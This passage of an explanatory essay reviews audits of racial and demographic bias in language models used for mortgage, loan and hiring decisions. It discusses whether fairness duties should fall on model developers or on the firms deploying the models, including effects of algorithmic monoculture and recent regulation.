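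The largest gaps came from the mortgage audit. Agarwal and colleagues showed the models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. One version gave the figures for the applicant's actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other gave those for a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B denied 55% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, but 34% of the same applications with the figures for a mostly white neighborhood. The paired neighborhoods could differ slightly in income, which may account for a little of the gap.

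Mistral denied the original and white versions of applications at nearly the same rate, but it gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51% of cases for the original and 8% for the white version. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. A lender that checked only approval rates would have missed this difference in reasons.

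Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues note that most of the models had not been trained on the study's prompt format, which may have weakened the instructions. The models also were not given credit scores, so they may have relied more on the neighborhood than they would in a bank. A lender would probably choose a larger model, too.

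All three audits included Llama 3.1 8B, and their results can't be summed up by saying that the model is biased for or against a group. Gao and colleagues, who used names on job applications, found that it had the strongest preference for Black candidates of any model they tested. Morla and colleagues, who used names on loan applications, found no consistent difference between groups. In the audit that used neighborhoods on mortgage applications, the model was much harsher on minority areas. The prompts and the signals of race differed too, so the task alone may not explain the contrast.

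None of these audits observed a real employer or lender, and the test itself can produce small effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as the demographic differences. Evidence on assistants is thinner. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used real conversations to test how Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answer different users. The answers differed more between users who had discussed different topics than between users who had discussed the same one. An assistant could therefore treat groups unequally without seeing a name, if the groups tend to discuss different topics.

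### Who should be responsible?

One reply is to assess fairness only in each deployment. The bank knows its applicants and its purpose, can compare outcomes across groups, and can change the model's inputs. In the mortgage audit, for example, the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents. A lender could leave that out, although other details might still reveal it. Testing can also be cheap. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20, not counting the expertise needed to design the test and interpret the results.

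The other reply is to give the developer duties that apply wherever the model is used, such as disclosing what went into the training data, publishing test results for likely uses, and warning customers when an update changes the model's behavior. Thousands of small firms can't each investigate the same model, and most of them can't retrain it. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge said that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling put pressure on the supplier as well as the employers. It lets the case proceed but does not settle whether Workday discriminated.

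Colorado's 2024 AI law put obligations on developers. The law that replaced it in May 2026 focuses more on the outcomes that systems produce, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Compliance is due on January 1, 2027, but the detailed rules were still in draft in late October. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

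Research on whether a model's biases carry over into its uses supports both replies. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple found that a model's biases before and after prompting were strongly correlated, at 0.94 or more for gender in a task about whom a pronoun refers to. None of the prompts they tried reduced bias consistently, so a customer who can only write prompts may be unable to correct the developer's mistakes. *From Global to Local* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text. Bias before adaptation was largely irrelevant to bias afterward, because different versions became alike once developers had adapted them to the same language model. Customers who retrain a model have more control over its biases than those who only prompt it, so they should probably bear more responsibility.

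The strongest argument for duties on developers is that no single customer can see some of the harm. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they choose independently, about 24% of applicants get no interview (0.75⁵). If all five use a model that gives them the same ranking, 75% get none. Each employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule in both cases. The simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also showed far more exclusion when every firm used the same model. Using different models from the same company made only a small difference.

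This also happens outside simulations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real decisions by algorithms from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants for many employers. It found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all of them, a rate that independent decisions would not have produced. These were specialized hiring algorithms, though, not general-purpose language models.

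Exclusion of this kind is not always unfair. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed, though probably different people. The worry is that the unemployed will come disproportionately from one group. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-trained models rejected 17.3% of applicants everywhere, compared with 5.6% for models without post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior. This was partly because the post-trained models were better at identifying qualified applicants. Separating merit from bias requires comparing equally qualified applicants across many employers, which a developer or regulator can do much more easily than any one firm.

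A larger version of the experiment by Lum and colleagues would help to decide between the replies. With about 30 current models and a dozen real tasks, researchers could reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 between bias in one task and bias in another. If such correlations were common, customers could learn a good deal from a developer's tests, and it would make sense to give developers most of the duty. If the correlations were near zero, each deployment would need its own test. Researchers should also give customers a biased model and see whether they can correct it with the tools they have. If better prompts and inputs were usually enough, that would favor responsibility in each deployment. If the bias could be corrected only by the developer retraining the model, a customer who found it in a test could escape it only by switching models.

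The evidence so far favors testing in each deployment, since Llama 3.1 8B's results differed so much between hiring and mortgages. Anti-bias prompts have been unreliable, however, so the evidence doesn't support leaving repairs to each deployment as well. Anthis and colleagues recommend both developer responsibility and testing in context. The two work well together because a bank that finds a gap in its mortgage decisions can report it to the developer, who can then check whether other lenders have the same problem.
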